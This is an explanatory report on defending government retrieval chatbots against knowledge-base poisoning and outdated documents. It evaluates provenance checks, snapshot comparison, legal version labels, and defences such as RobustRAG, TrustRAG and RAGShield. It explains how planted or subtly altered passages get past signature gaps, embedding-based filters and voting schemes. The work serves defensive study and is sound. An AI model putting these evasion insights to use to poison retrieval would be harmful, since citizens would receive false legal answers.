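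Suppose a store has 1,000 documents, each on a different subject. It accepts only signed documents on 950 of the subjects, but also accepts unsigned ones on the other 50 because the publisher doesn't sign its documents. The heating grant is one of those 50. An unsigned page about the grant faces no signature check, so an attacker who can get one into the store still succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is 20 times the supposed maximum of 4 percent.

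The same point can be written generally. For each of M targeted questions, let aᵢ be the success rate without a defence, and let uᵢ be 1 if the store accepts unsigned documents on that subject and 0 if it doesn't. If signatures are the only barrier, the success rate for an outsider is

(1/M) × Σ aᵢuᵢ

An attacker who picks only questions with uᵢ = 1 succeeds at the full undefended rate, whatever p is. Insiders break the guarantee even when every document is signed. The later version of RAGShield includes a proof that an attacker with a valid signing key does as well against a provenance check as against no defence.

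If an operator reports that 95 percent of its documents are signed, an inspector still learns little about the risk to any particular rule. The signed documents may be mostly statutes, while most questions from citizens draw on unsigned guidance. A list of the subjects on which the operator accepts unsigned documents would be more useful, and those subjects should get the closest human review.

### Filtering unlisted documents at retrieval

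Some systems let every document into the index and use the manifest later, when they choose passages for an answer. Yingyan He tested this approach on the poisoned building guidance. The filter ranked each chunk with the score

S = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier penalty

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. A chunk earned one point of trust if its file was in the manifest and another if its hash matched, and lost a point if it couldn't be traced to the manifest. Genuine chunks therefore had a trust value of 2 and planted ones −1, which pushed the planted chunks below the cut-off for the model's input.

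The filter cut the success rate of the attack on the knowledge graph from 15.7 to 2.3 percent and raised the share of targeted questions answered correctly from 42 to 86 percent, with no refusals. In one run with the filter and the thesis's other defences on, about 55 planted chunks per question were among the candidates, but none reached the model's input as a chunk.

Accuracy on ordinary questions depended on the settings. In one configuration it didn't change, though the margin of error allowed for a loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the preset limit of 5. In another, it fell by 32 points. The manifest can't have caused that loss, because every genuine chunk had the same trust value in both configurations. The two differed in the outlier penalty, which lowered the score of chunks that one search method ranked highly and the others missed. Evidently this penalized many genuine chunks.

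The filter excluded any unlisted document, whether or not it was true, so it would also exclude a genuine amendment that nobody had registered yet. To measure the effect of this, Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the index and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The chatbot answered 3 questions correctly without the amendment, 16 with it indexed and listed, and 17 with it indexed but unlisted, so the filter did not seem to reduce accuracy.

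LightRAG's graph includes written descriptions that merge text from several documents without recording which document each statement came from. The filter blocked the amendment's chunks, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through these descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where it could be recognised. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. Yingyan He captured the model's full input three times for each of two targeted questions, and the false claim appeared in the graph descriptions every time but never in the chunks.

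In a graph-based system, a manifest has to control indexing, because a document's content can spread to places that a filter applied after indexing doesn't check. In a chatbot without a graph, the same filter would block the main route for poisoned content, but it would probably also hide an amendment missing from the manifest. That chatbot is better compared with the run without the amendment, which had 3 correct answers out of 20.

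A milder option is to keep doubtful documents in the store but label them as less credible. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) introduced the graph attack that Yingyan He adapted, which succeeded up to 98 percent of the time in the paper's own tests. Credibility labels on the stored entries cut the attack's success rate from 89.2 to 45.7 percent in one test, and were the most effective defence the researchers tried, according to He. The model still read the labelled text and often relied on it, whereas an admission check keeps rejected documents out of the store. The two experiments used different questions and scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

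### Insiders, official mistakes and late amendments

The second approver is the main protection against an authorised insider. For the approval to be more than a formality, the approver should see the old and new versions side by side, with every changed number, date and condition marked, and check those changes against the law. It helps if the approver works in a different team. Two people who collude, or one person with two people's passwords, can still get a false document admitted without any irregularity in the record, though an investigator can use the record to identify whose accounts to examine.

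An admission check will also pass an official page that is wrong. If the department types 31 March for 31 January, the page will still have the right address, a matching hash and perhaps a valid signature. According to GPO's help page, its signature shows that a document "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO", which doesn't rule out errors made before publication. Trust levels help a little by ranking the regulation above the guidance, so a reviewer who finds a conflict knows which text to follow.

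Checking documents before admitting them delays updates for honest users. In the earlier example, a chatbot gets 500 questions a month about one rule. If a change takes effect at once and admission takes two days, about 33 people could get an outdated answer. An operator can reduce that number by checking amendments early, because publishers often release them in advance. Yingyan He's larger collections already contained amendments to the building guidance 18 days before they took effect, which would leave ample time for two people to check them. For an urgent change, the operator can have both approvers on call and make the chatbot link to the official page until they finish. Urgent documents still need the check, because an attacker could otherwise avoid it by labelling a false amendment urgent.

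The check works especially well against invented amendments like those in the building-guidance experiment, because the source owner will find no official record of them.

### Matching the steps to security standards

Government operators usually have to show auditors which security controls they apply. In the United States, the main catalogue of these controls is SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Patil maps RAGShield to SP 800-53, and most of that mapping also applies to the admission procedure.

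| Step | Control in Patil's mapping |
|---|---|
| Check the document's origin | SA-12, supply chain protection |
| Compare hashes | SI-7, information integrity |
| Remove hidden text | SI-10, input validation |
| Attach trust levels | SC-16, security attributes |
| Approve changes again before indexing | CM-3, change control |
| Log each decision | AU-2, event logging |

The first row cites SA-12, but Revision 5 of the catalogue withdrew that control and moved supply-chain controls into a new family, SR. An operator should cite the relevant SR controls instead.

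NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, as He notes, lists data poisoning among its information-security risks and recommends actions on provenance. In 2025 NIST published a concept paper on overlays, which would select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for AI systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance the same year recommending that organisations track where AI data comes from and use digital signatures to authenticate changes to it. NIST revises the SP 800-53 catalogue between editions, so a compliance file should give the release it follows as well as the control numbers.

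## Keeping track of versions of the law and of the knowledge base

An admission check examines a document once, but the law may change the next day, so an operator needs to keep two histories. The history of the law records when a legislature or minister made a rule, when the rule took effect, and when later laws amended or repealed it. The history of the knowledge base records when the team added, edited, re-indexed or removed a document.

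Suppose the income limit for the heating grant rises on 1 December, but the new text reaches the store on 4 December. A citizen who asks on 2 December gets the old limit. The law's history shows that this limit had expired, and the store's history shows that the chatbot still had only the old text, so the cause was a late update. If the store had received the new text on time, the same wrong answer would suggest a fault in the search or the model.

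The knowledge base needs to keep old versions of the law because citizens also ask about the past. Someone completing last year's tax return needs last year's thresholds, and someone appealing against an old decision needs the rule that applied when the agency made it.

### The law on a given date

A point-in-time version is the text of a law as it stood in force on a given date. The British site legislation.gov.uk creates a new version of a provision whenever its text changes. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, each version has a start date, when it first had any effect, and a stop date, when a new version replaced it or it otherwise ceased to apply. For example, the site labels the *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981* as it stood on 10 August 2016 with the stop date 3 February 2017.

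Notes under each provision explain its history. An "F-note" cites the authority for a change to the words, and an "I-note" gives details of commencement. A "C-note" records that another law has changed the meaning or scope of a provision without altering its words. A program that only compares texts will miss such a change.

The site's identifiers can include a date, so uksi/2013/376/2022-05-04 refers to the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 as they stood on 4 May 2022. A date isn't always enough to identify a version, because a provision can differ between parts of the country. Section 3 of the Dogs Act 1906 stopped applying in England and Wales in April 2008 but remained in force in Scotland.

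Even this official record lags behind the law. The editors aim to apply each amendment within three months of its taking effect and usually do so sooner. Until then, a notice lists the outstanding changes, but it typically takes four to eight weeks to prepare. The site keeps all Acts up to date, but only a selection of the regulations made before 2014.

The contents page of the *Finance Act 2004* carries a warning that the editors have not yet made some changes, but the site shows details of those changes only with the latest or prospective version of a law. A program that always requests the text for a particular date could therefore collect an incomplete text without any warning. It is safer to fetch the latest version, record any outstanding changes, and use dated versions for the history.

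Other publishers use shared standards. Under the European Legislation Identifier (ELI), a voluntary scheme that EU governments endorsed in 2012, participating official publishers give their laws stable web identifiers and describe them with a common set of labels. These include the date a law entered into force, the date it ceased to apply and the laws it amends. A chatbot that covers several countries can read the labels the same way for each, wherever the publisher has filled them in.

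Akoma Ntoso, a standard XML format for legal documents, distinguishes a law (a "work") from its versions in different languages or at different dates ("expressions"). OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Naming Convention Version 1.0* (2019) sets out how to name them. *Help and examples*, a guide to a University of Bologna tool for finding laws by these names, shows the British Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 as one work with two dated versions. Laws.Africa's *Single work expression* explains that programs can request an amended version of a law in that publisher's collection by its date. According to the *Legislation.gov.uk data reuse documentation*, British law is also available in Akoma Ntoso, with all the metadata from the site's own format.

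The main benefit for a chatbot is that a provision keeps its identifier when its words change. The operator can then match the old text of regulation 7 to the new text, even if the rest of the document has changed completely.

### Law in signed repositories

Some law is available in Git, the version-control system programmers use to track changes to code. Git stores each set of changes as a commit and identifies it by a hash, which depends partly on the commit before it. Rewriting an old commit therefore changes the hash of every later one. People who kept the original hashes can detect the tampering, but someone downloading the history for the first time could get a rewritten version and find nothing wrong with it.

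The Archive Framework, from the non-profit Open Law Library, adds signatures to deal with this. A separate repository lists the approved commit for each collection of laws, and authorised people sign the list. The publisher can require several signatures. If an attacker steals a login to the hosting site and changes the text of a law, the altered commit won't match the signed list, and anyone who runs the framework's check will see it fail. The Council of the District of Columbia publishes the District's code with the Open Law Library's system.

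A reader still has to start with a genuine copy of the signing keys. Only a few jurisdictions publish law this way, and the method does little for chatbots that rely on guidance. But an operator can use Git for its own store and get a dated record of every change to every document.

### The effect of one outdated document

A chatbot can retrieve an expired rule without an attacker's help. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured the effects of this using 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official source had replaced an earlier correct answer with a different one: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software.

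Each model first answered the questions without any documents. The researchers then gave it one short, dated statement of the old answer, and counted the answer as poisoned if the model had been right before and was now wrong. For a model m, the poisoning rate is

P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[answer with the outdated document ≠ current answer]

where E is the set of questions that m answered correctly on its own. This leaves out mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

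When the prompt told models to follow the document over their own knowledge, one outdated document overturned 17 to 91 percent of correct answers, across four open models and four subjects. Medicine had the highest rates and software the lowest. The results for law were in between:

| Model | Legal questions answered correctly without documents | Overturned by one outdated document |
|---|---|---|
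| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 | 34 (62%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54 | 33 (61%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 26 (35%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 12 (26%) |

The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one, so a bigger model isn't a reliable defence. A separate stress test used GPT-5.5 and a smaller set of legal questions. On its own, the model gave the current answer to at least 92 percent of the questions in every subject, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

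In medicine, instructing the models to follow the document roughly doubled the poisoning rate compared with a neutral heading and no such instruction. The rate rose from 37 to 75 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 30 to 66 percent for the smaller Llama model. In law, the full instruction had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 44 to 62 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 17 to 20 percent for the smaller Llama model. GOV.UK Chat is closer to the instructed condition because it has to answer only from the retrieved guidance.

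Turning retrieval off would leave models less reliable on recent changes. The twelve models that took the medical test got 88 to 100 percent of long-settled reversals right unaided, but only 61 to 90 percent of recent ones. The six models tested with documents corrected 97 to 100 percent of their medical errors when given a current document instead of an outdated one. Models readily follow whichever document they get, so the operator has to make sure it is the right one.

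These experiments used one-sentence documents, each stating a single recommendation. A real chatbot would usually retrieve longer passages, and often the current rule alongside the old one. The rates therefore describe what can happen when a model receives only the outdated text.

### Why a date on the document isn't enough

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether models could tell when a document had expired. For each of 50 reversals, they showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the question's date, setting it once before the rule expired and once after. A perfect model would always give the old answer for the earlier date and never for the later one.

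The researchers' score is the share of old answers before expiry minus the share after it. A perfect score is 100 points, and a model that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

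The poor scores in the "dates only" column are understandable, because a document from 2015 may still be good law, and its date doesn't show whether a later rule has replaced it. With an explicit statement of when the rule stopped applying, the large models were almost perfect, but the small ones still made many mistakes.

To find out how the large models used this information, the researchers copied the internal values representing the question's date from one version of a prompt into the other. This shifted the models' preference strongly towards the answer that fit the copied date, while copying the values for the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved were also used in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, which suggests the models can apply an expiry date by simple comparison if they are given one.

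Asking the model to judge whether a document is current is much less reliable. The smaller Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. The smaller Qwen model labelled most of the outdated ones "uncertain". In separate prompts, both models still gave wrong answers to about two-thirds or more of the questions for which they had labelled the outdated document superseded or uncertain.

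### Preferring newer documents

An obvious remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a store that held one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their formula scored a document d for a question q as

s(d, q) = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the store to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing an earlier rule.

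With correct dates, this ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law. In law, the rate fell from 64 to 54 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 70 to 61 percent for GPT-4o, so more than half of the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, the improvement in law shrank to 1 point for Qwen and 4 for GPT-4o, and neither change was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the ranking never chose the current document in any subject.

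A preference for recent documents also helps a fabricated amendment rank higher. Suppose the oldest document in a store dates from 2015, the genuine rule from 2021, and a false notice claims to replace that rule in 2026. If the genuine rule has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, its score is 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67. A false notice with a similarity of only 0.60 scores 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.90. The genuine rule would have ranked first on similarity alone. The term for supersession, which should help the chatbot find real amendments, also raises the score of a document that falsely claims to be one. Chatbots already tend to accept invented amendments, as the building-regulation experiment found, and this ranking would make that problem worse.

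The formula also puts old laws that are still in force at a disadvantage, because it gives them little or no credit for recency. Whether a rule applies depends on its dates in force, which the operator should take from the official record of the law rather than the document's own text.

### Labels for every chunk

The chatbot retrieves chunks, so each chunk needs its own version labels. A label on the whole document isn't enough, because one regulation in it may have changed last month and the next one ten years ago. Here are the labels for two versions of an invented rule on the heating grant:

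| Field | Earlier chunk | Current chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Heating Grant Regulations 2019 | Heating Grant Regulations 2019 |
| Provision | Regulation 7(1) | Regulation 7(1) |
| Edition | Consolidated text of 1 September 2023 | Consolidated text of 1 December 2026 |
| In force from | 1 September 2023 | 1 December 2026 |
| In force to | 1 December 2026 | None recorded |
| Superseded by | Regulation 2(a), Heating Grant (Amendment) Regulations 2026 | None recorded |
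| Hash | SHA-256: 91d2…07ab | SHA-256: c4e8…5f30 |

If a question concerns the date t, the search should return a chunk only when

in force from ≤ t < in force to

and should treat an empty end date as open. For most questions t is today. For "What was the limit in October?", it is a date in October, and the search should return the earlier chunk. A law with different versions in different places needs an extra field for the area.

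The operator should also put the dates into the text the model reads, for example "This rule applied until 30 November 2026." In the experiments on expiry dates, such statements made the large models switch to the right answer. "None recorded" needs care because it can mean either that the rule is still in force or that nobody has updated the label.

Guidance is harder to label because a guidance page usually shows when the department last updated it, which may have nothing to do with when the rule began. The source owner can link each statement of a threshold or deadline to the provision it explains, so that the team has a list of guidance chunks to check when the provision changes.

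### Naming the governing instrument

A chatbot may retrieve the right text but attribute it to the wrong law. Yingyan He asked the building-regulation chatbot 12 questions about versions. The test, run on 12 September 2026, 18 days before some amendments took effect, used stores of 2, 70 and 192 documents, none of them poisoned.

Two of the questions tested whether the chatbot would name the instrument that governed a rule, and it failed both with all three stores. In one, it attributed a 7.5-metre limit to the 2019 edition of the guidance, which contained the same number, but the correct source was a replacement table from 2026. In the other, with the two larger stores, it presented a 2026 rule for taller blocks of flats as current, although the rule was not yet in force. It did so even when it cited the 2026 amendment booklet.

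Two questions are a very small sample, and the smallest store didn't contain the 2026 amendments, so its chatbot could not have named them. With both larger stores, the chatbot answered correctly when asked directly whether a particular provision was in force. It had evidently retrieved the relevant document, but it left out the commencement date unless the question was about commencement. He connects this omission to the lack of edition metadata in the text the model received, and recommends that every answer about a regulatory value give the instrument, the edition and the commencement date.

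That format helps citizens as well as inspectors, because both can look up a claim such as "£22,000, under regulation 7(1) as amended from 1 December 2026".

### Reviewing what changed between two snapshots

A snapshot is a dated copy of the whole knowledge base and its settings. It should include the documents, the chunks, their labels, the version of the embedding model and the search settings, because a change to any of these can alter which passages the chatbot retrieves. The operator can save a full copy at intervals and only the changes in between.

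A team can compare two snapshots of the store and check every change against the law. In this invented example, the Heating Grant (Amendment) Regulations 2026 take effect on 1 December, raising the income limit and letting tenants apply. The team takes snapshots on 30 November and 2 December.

A program first pairs the chunks by instrument and provision, then discards every pair whose hashes match. This is quick even for a store of 700,000 chunks. It compares the remaining pairs sentence by sentence and lists any provisions that exist in only one snapshot. The reviewer gets four changes:

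| Location | 30 November | 2 December | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 7(1) | "income below £20,000" | "income below £22,000" | Amending regulation 2(a) |
| Regulation 7(3) | No such paragraph | "A tenant may apply." | Amending regulation 2(b) |
| Guidance, "Who can apply" | "£20,000" | "£22,000" | Amending regulation 2(a) |
| Guidance, "When to apply" | "by 31 January" | "by 31 March" | None found |

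The first three changes match the amending instrument. The fourth changes the deadline, which is not in the instrument, so it is suspicious. The reviewer temporarily restores the old sentence and asks the department who changed it and why. Without the comparison, the false deadline would have been easy to miss because everyone expected the guidance to change that day.

The reviewer has to read the amending instrument on the official site, not in the chatbot's own store, where an attacker could have planted a false amendment to explain a false change. For British law, *Changes to Legislation* has searchable lists of changes made by laws enacted since 2002. The lists lag behind new laws, so for a recent change the reviewer should read the new law itself, which the site aims to publish within 24 hours after the printed version.

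The same check should also look for missing changes. If an amendment was due to change regulation 9 but the comparison shows no change there, the knowledge base is out of date.

This review also catches changes that don't alter any figures, such as deleting "except in the old town" from a guide to keeping hens. It only works for text already in the store. A newly planted document has no earlier version to compare it with, so the admission check has to catch it.

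Many unmatched changes will be innocent, such as when departments rewrite pages to make them clearer or editors correct misprints. A large service can send sentences with an altered number, date or condition to a legal reviewer, and accept the department's recorded approval for the rest. It should avoid changing its chunking method on the same day as its content, because new chunk boundaries alter almost every hash and reviewers could miss a real change among thousands of meaningless ones.

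### When an official site loses part of the law

An unmatched change can also come from the official source. On 6 August 2025, readers noticed that the end of Article I, Section 8 and all of Sections 9 and 10 had disappeared from the Constitution Annotated, the Library of Congress's online edition of the US Constitution with legal commentary. Section 9 limits the government's power to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court.

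The Library restored the text the same day and blamed a coding error. Its staff had accidentally removed an XML tag while updating the commentary, which stopped the site from showing the rest of Article I. No evidence of a political motive has emerged, though some people had suspected one, partly because officials had recently talked about suspending habeas corpus.

The Constitution had not changed, but a chatbot that copied the site that day could have deleted the sections from its store. If a citizen had then asked about habeas corpus, the search would have found nothing from Section 9. The site's address was genuine and its connection secure, so a check of the document's origin would have passed.

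A comparison of snapshots would have flagged the deletion, because it matched no constitutional amendment. The indexing program should hold back any deletion of a whole provision until a person confirms it, and the operator should compare important texts with a second official copy, such as a signed PDF from the US Government Publishing Office.

### Changes to instructions, filters and models

A chatbot's answers can also change without any change to its documents. America.gov, the US government's chatbot, launched on 29 September 2026. When reporters asked about the 2020 presidential election, it at first contradicted President Trump's claim that he had won. Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political questions".

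The next day, an Axios reporter asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had won, according to Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. Later that day, the first reporter again got answers like those at the launch. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden.

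Fortune stated in its headline on Weissert's report that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but the reporting doesn't establish this. Someone may have changed the hidden instructions or filters. Lotz also describes several innocent explanations from David Nesting, a former federal technology official. The questions may have been close to the limit of what the model treated as too political, so that chance decided whether it answered. The service uses two models, Google's Gemini and Grok from Elon Musk's company, which may treat such questions differently. It can also reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. The agency responsible didn't immediately answer questions about its filters, and outsiders couldn't tell these explanations apart.

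A public log of changes would have settled much of this. For each change to the instructions, filters, models, search settings or stored answers, an operator can publish the time, the reason and the official who approved it. The operator can also test the chatbot before and after the change on a fixed set of questions with verified answers, asking each question several times, and publish the difference. If the log showed no change on 29 September, chance or stored answers would become the more likely explanation. A logged filter change would allow the public to debate the filter itself.

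The same log would help with questions about benefits or tax. A filter meant to block political commentary might also block a question about a disputed regulation, and citizens would see only a refusal. An investigator looking for a poisoned document could waste days if the real cause was a new instruction.

If operators object that publishing the chatbot's instructions would help people get round them, they can publish a plain description of each change and a hash of the full text, and give the full text only to an inspector. The inspector can then use the hash to confirm that the text is the version the chatbot used on a given date.

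A log that records only the model's name may not show that the supplier has changed the model. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek began serving a newer model under the name that Yingyan He was already using for the building-regulation chatbot. DeepSeek's system reported the new version with its answers, so an operator that saves the reported version with every answer can find the day the model changed.

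## Finding altered content that is already in the knowledge base

Comparing snapshots shows what has changed since the first one, but not whether that one already contained altered pages. Two hurried approvers may also have let an altered page through since then. To find such pages, the operator has to check the content itself.

A check can scan the whole knowledge base at intervals or examine only the passages retrieved for a question. The second kind, a query-time filter, removes suspicious passages before the model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, describe it as the dominant published defence against poisoning.

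False alarms are a serious problem for both scans and query-time filters. Suppose a store of 700,000 chunks contains 100 altered ones, and a scan catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 altered chunks and about 7,000 genuine ones, so reviewers have to read nearly 80 chunks for each altered one they find. A query-time filter creates less work, but each false alarm withholds a genuine passage from the model, and that passage may contain the exception the citizen needed to know about.

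### Looking for text that stands out

The simplest filters flag passages that differ from the rest. Many measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text's words poorly. Perplexity can expose garbled text, but a false passage in fluent official English scores much like a genuine one.

FilterRAG counts words instead. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first have a small language model answer the question from one retrieved passage. The filter then picks out the words in the passage that resemble words in the question or in that answer, and calculates

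density = occurrences of those words ÷ number of different words in the passage

It discards the passage if the density reaches a set limit, on the reasoning that a planted passage has to match the question and also push a particular answer, so it repeats words from both. But good guidance often does the same. A short page headed "How do I apply for a UTR?" would have a high density because it answers the question people ask. Changing 31 January to 31 March on an official page, however, would barely affect its density.

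Some detectors use the search scores of the retrieved passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested one that measures the gap between scores and makes the chatbot decline to answer if the pattern looks unusual. With one planted passage, it stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from more than one document. When the attacker planted five passages per question and the search returned five, it stopped none of 96, probably because the planted passages looked normal together instead of standing out from genuine ones as a single passage had.

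Kumar and Sahaym found a more basic problem in how researchers test filters. The code released with PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they examined used passages like this, and another 5 used passages that stood out because of their length or repetition. A filter can do well in such tests by detecting these features.

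To measure the effect, they ran ten defences on four text collections and added a crude reference check that mainly looks for the user's question in each passage. They then deleted the question from the planted passages in the general collection and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93 percent of those passages. The table shows five of the defences and the reference check.

| Check | Planted legal passages missed | Genuine legal passages flagged | Planted general passages missed | Same passages missed without the question |
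|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 55% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RAGuard (word patterns and similarity to the question) | 8% | 11% | 19% | 76% |
| TrustRAG, first stage (clustering) | 0.4% | 15% | 0% | 7% |
| RAGDefender (clustering and shared terms) | 34% | 3% | 5% | 17% |
| Contradiction check | 79% | 51% | 94% | 87% |
| Crude search for the question | 8% | 3% | 0% | 88% |

The crude check matched or beat most of the real defences until the question was removed, at which point RAGuard's misses quadrupled. When a filter is reported to catch nearly all poison, operators should therefore ask how the researchers made the poison and how many genuine passages the filter removed. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the filter as deployed.

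The legal collection consisted of commercial contracts split into equal chunks of 150 words. The planted passages varied in length, which may have made them easier to spot than they would be among statutes. They were also new texts, and an official page with one altered figure would be harder to find because the rest of it is genuine.

### Voting and clustering

RobustRAG is designed to limit the influence of any one passage. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and a program combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that enough of them share. If three passages give the heating grant's deadline as 31 January and one altered passage gives 31 March, the program discards the false date.

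If an attacker controls no more than a set number of the retrieved passages, the method's developers can also calculate a minimum share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly, whatever those passages contain. According to Xu and colleagues, this certified accuracy was 69 to 71 percent on a set of multiple-choice questions, but only 31 to 38 percent on a related set without choices. The guarantee holds only while genuine evidence outweighs the planted evidence. An obscure rule may appear in only one passage, and if someone has altered that passage, the system has no genuine evidence to weigh against it.

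Voting also works poorly for legal questions because rules and their exceptions often sit in different places. If four passages state a general rule and a fifth contains the exception, the four may outvote the fifth. The chatbot would then give a misleading answer even though the knowledge base is accurate.

In the first of its two stages, TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes groups whose passages are too similar, assuming that an attacker's passages resemble each other. In the legal test, this caught almost all the altered passages, but it also removed 15 percent of the genuine ones. In a collection of financial documents, it removed 67 percent of the genuine passages. Official stores contain many passages that are similar for good reasons, such as last year's and this year's guidance on the same benefit. This stage can also miss a lone altered passage,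 because there are no other altered passages to group it with.

In the second stage, the model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and resolves any conflicts. This is sensible for well-known facts, but, as with invented amendments, the model's training can't help it check a threshold that changed last month.

Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of voting and TrustRAG, using a second model to classify whether each answer endorsed the false claim or only mentioned it. With one planted passage per question, 42 of 100 answers to Natural Questions endorsed the false claim without a defence, compared with 20 with voting and 7 with TrustRAG. When planted passages filled the results, 57 percent of answers with voting endorsed the false claim, compared with 3 percent with TrustRAG, counting only questions for which the second model could classify both methods' answers.

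TrustRAG's low figures may partly reflect vague answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no poisoning, the judge couldn't tell whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, up from 80 without a defence. A chatbot that gives vague answers will rarely repeat a falsehood, but it also won't help people who need specific information, such as a deadline.

Warning the model about unreliable evidence seems to make it endorse false claims more often. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about such evidence, endorsement of the false claim rose from 42 to 55 percent on Natural Questions and from 35 to 61 percent on HotpotQA.

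### Contradictions between passages

If one passage gives a deadline of 31 January and another gives 31 March, a program that compares texts should detect the conflict. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A defence called ReliabilityRAG applies such a model to every pair of retrieved passages and keeps the largest group without contradictions.

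On legal text, Kumar and Sahaym's version of this check flagged 21 percent of the planted passages and 51 percent of the genuine ones, so a flag made a passage more likely to be genuine. This probably happened for two reasons. Five planted passages that agree with each other can form the largest consistent group, which makes the genuine passages look out of place. Genuine contracts also differ from one another because each records a different deal.

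Government documents can also differ for legitimate reasons. The income limit for a grant may depend on the year, region and household size, and a comparison that ignores these will flag two correct passages as conflicting. The check was also slow, taking about seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor. It would be more practical to run it overnight and compare only passages about the same provision, area and date.

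### Why embeddings miss an altered number

Several of these methods rely on embeddings, and embeddings hardly register a changed figure. The main reason is averaging. Many embedding models produce a list of numbers, or vector, for each token (a word or part of a word) and then average the vectors to represent the whole passage. For a passage of n tokens with vectors h₁ to hₙ, the embedding is

e = (1/n) × Σ hᵢ

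If someone changes only token j, the embedding moves by

(hⱼ′ − hⱼ) ÷ n

Changing one token moves the embedding less when the passage is longer. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and its embedding has a length of 1. If the vector for one token changes by a full unit, at right angles to the embedding, the embedding moves by 0.01. The similarity between the old and new embeddings is then 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.99995, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. In real models, a changed token also affects the vectors of its neighbours, but measurements give a similar result. In the second version of RAGShield, Patil reports a similarity of 0.9998 after changing $22,500 to $72,500.

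The first version had claimed the opposite, that even a change from $15,000 to $15,500 would "shift the embedding away from the established consensus" and allow its detectors to detect it. Its own results suggested otherwise, since the average similarity between an original passage and its altered copy was 0.9964 in the insider test described earlier.

The first version's contradiction check flagged a new document only if its similarity to an official one fell between 0.55 and 0.92, the range for texts on the same topic that make different claims. A nearly perfect copy scores above that range, so it would pass. A separate check looked for existing documents similar enough to support the new one, and it would count the original page as support for the forged copy.

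This weakness affects any filter that groups or ranks passages by embedding alone. In Patil's tests of altered figures on an artificial collection, 79 to 90 percent of attacks succeeded against versions of RobustRAG, TrustRAG and a third defence. However, Patil rebuilt these defences from their published descriptions and treated them all as methods that analyse embeddings. The original RobustRAG uses voting on answers, so this test is weak evidence of how well it would perform.

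### Checking figures against a claim registry

A claim registry is a table of facts taken from official texts, such as thresholds and deadlines. The second version of RAGShield compares the figures in each passage with such a table, so it can detect a small change to a number as readily as a large one.

Take a passage in which someone has changed the US standard deduction for a single taxpayer, an amount of income free of tax, from $15,000 to $15,500. The check has five steps:

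1. **Extract the claim.** A program finds the figure and uses the words around it to work out what it measures. The result is a short record: standard deduction, single taxpayer, 2025, $15,500.
2. **Look up independent sources.** Suppose the registry holds the same item from three other official documents, all of which give $15,000.
3. **Measure agreement.** A simple measure is the share of sources that give each value. Here $15,000 has three of the four sources, including the passage, and $15,500 has one.
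4. **Check the change calendar.** This lists when each figure is due to change. The US tax agency usually publishes new amounts in October or November, so a new value that appears in March needs an explanation.
5. **Flag the passage.** The program marks the claim as disputed or suspicious.

RAGShield then replaces the flagged passage with the most trusted one that contains the majority's figure. A public service should also alert a person, because a flag can also mean the law has changed. In July 2025, Congress raised this same deduction to $15,750, well outside the usual season. For a while, most documents would still have given $15,000, so an automatic replacement would have restored the outdated figure.

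Patil tested the check on 2,742 passages from the tax agency's publications with 430 altered figures, and it caught all 430. Patil estimates that the check takes about 12 minutes to process 100,000 documents and 8 milliseconds per question.

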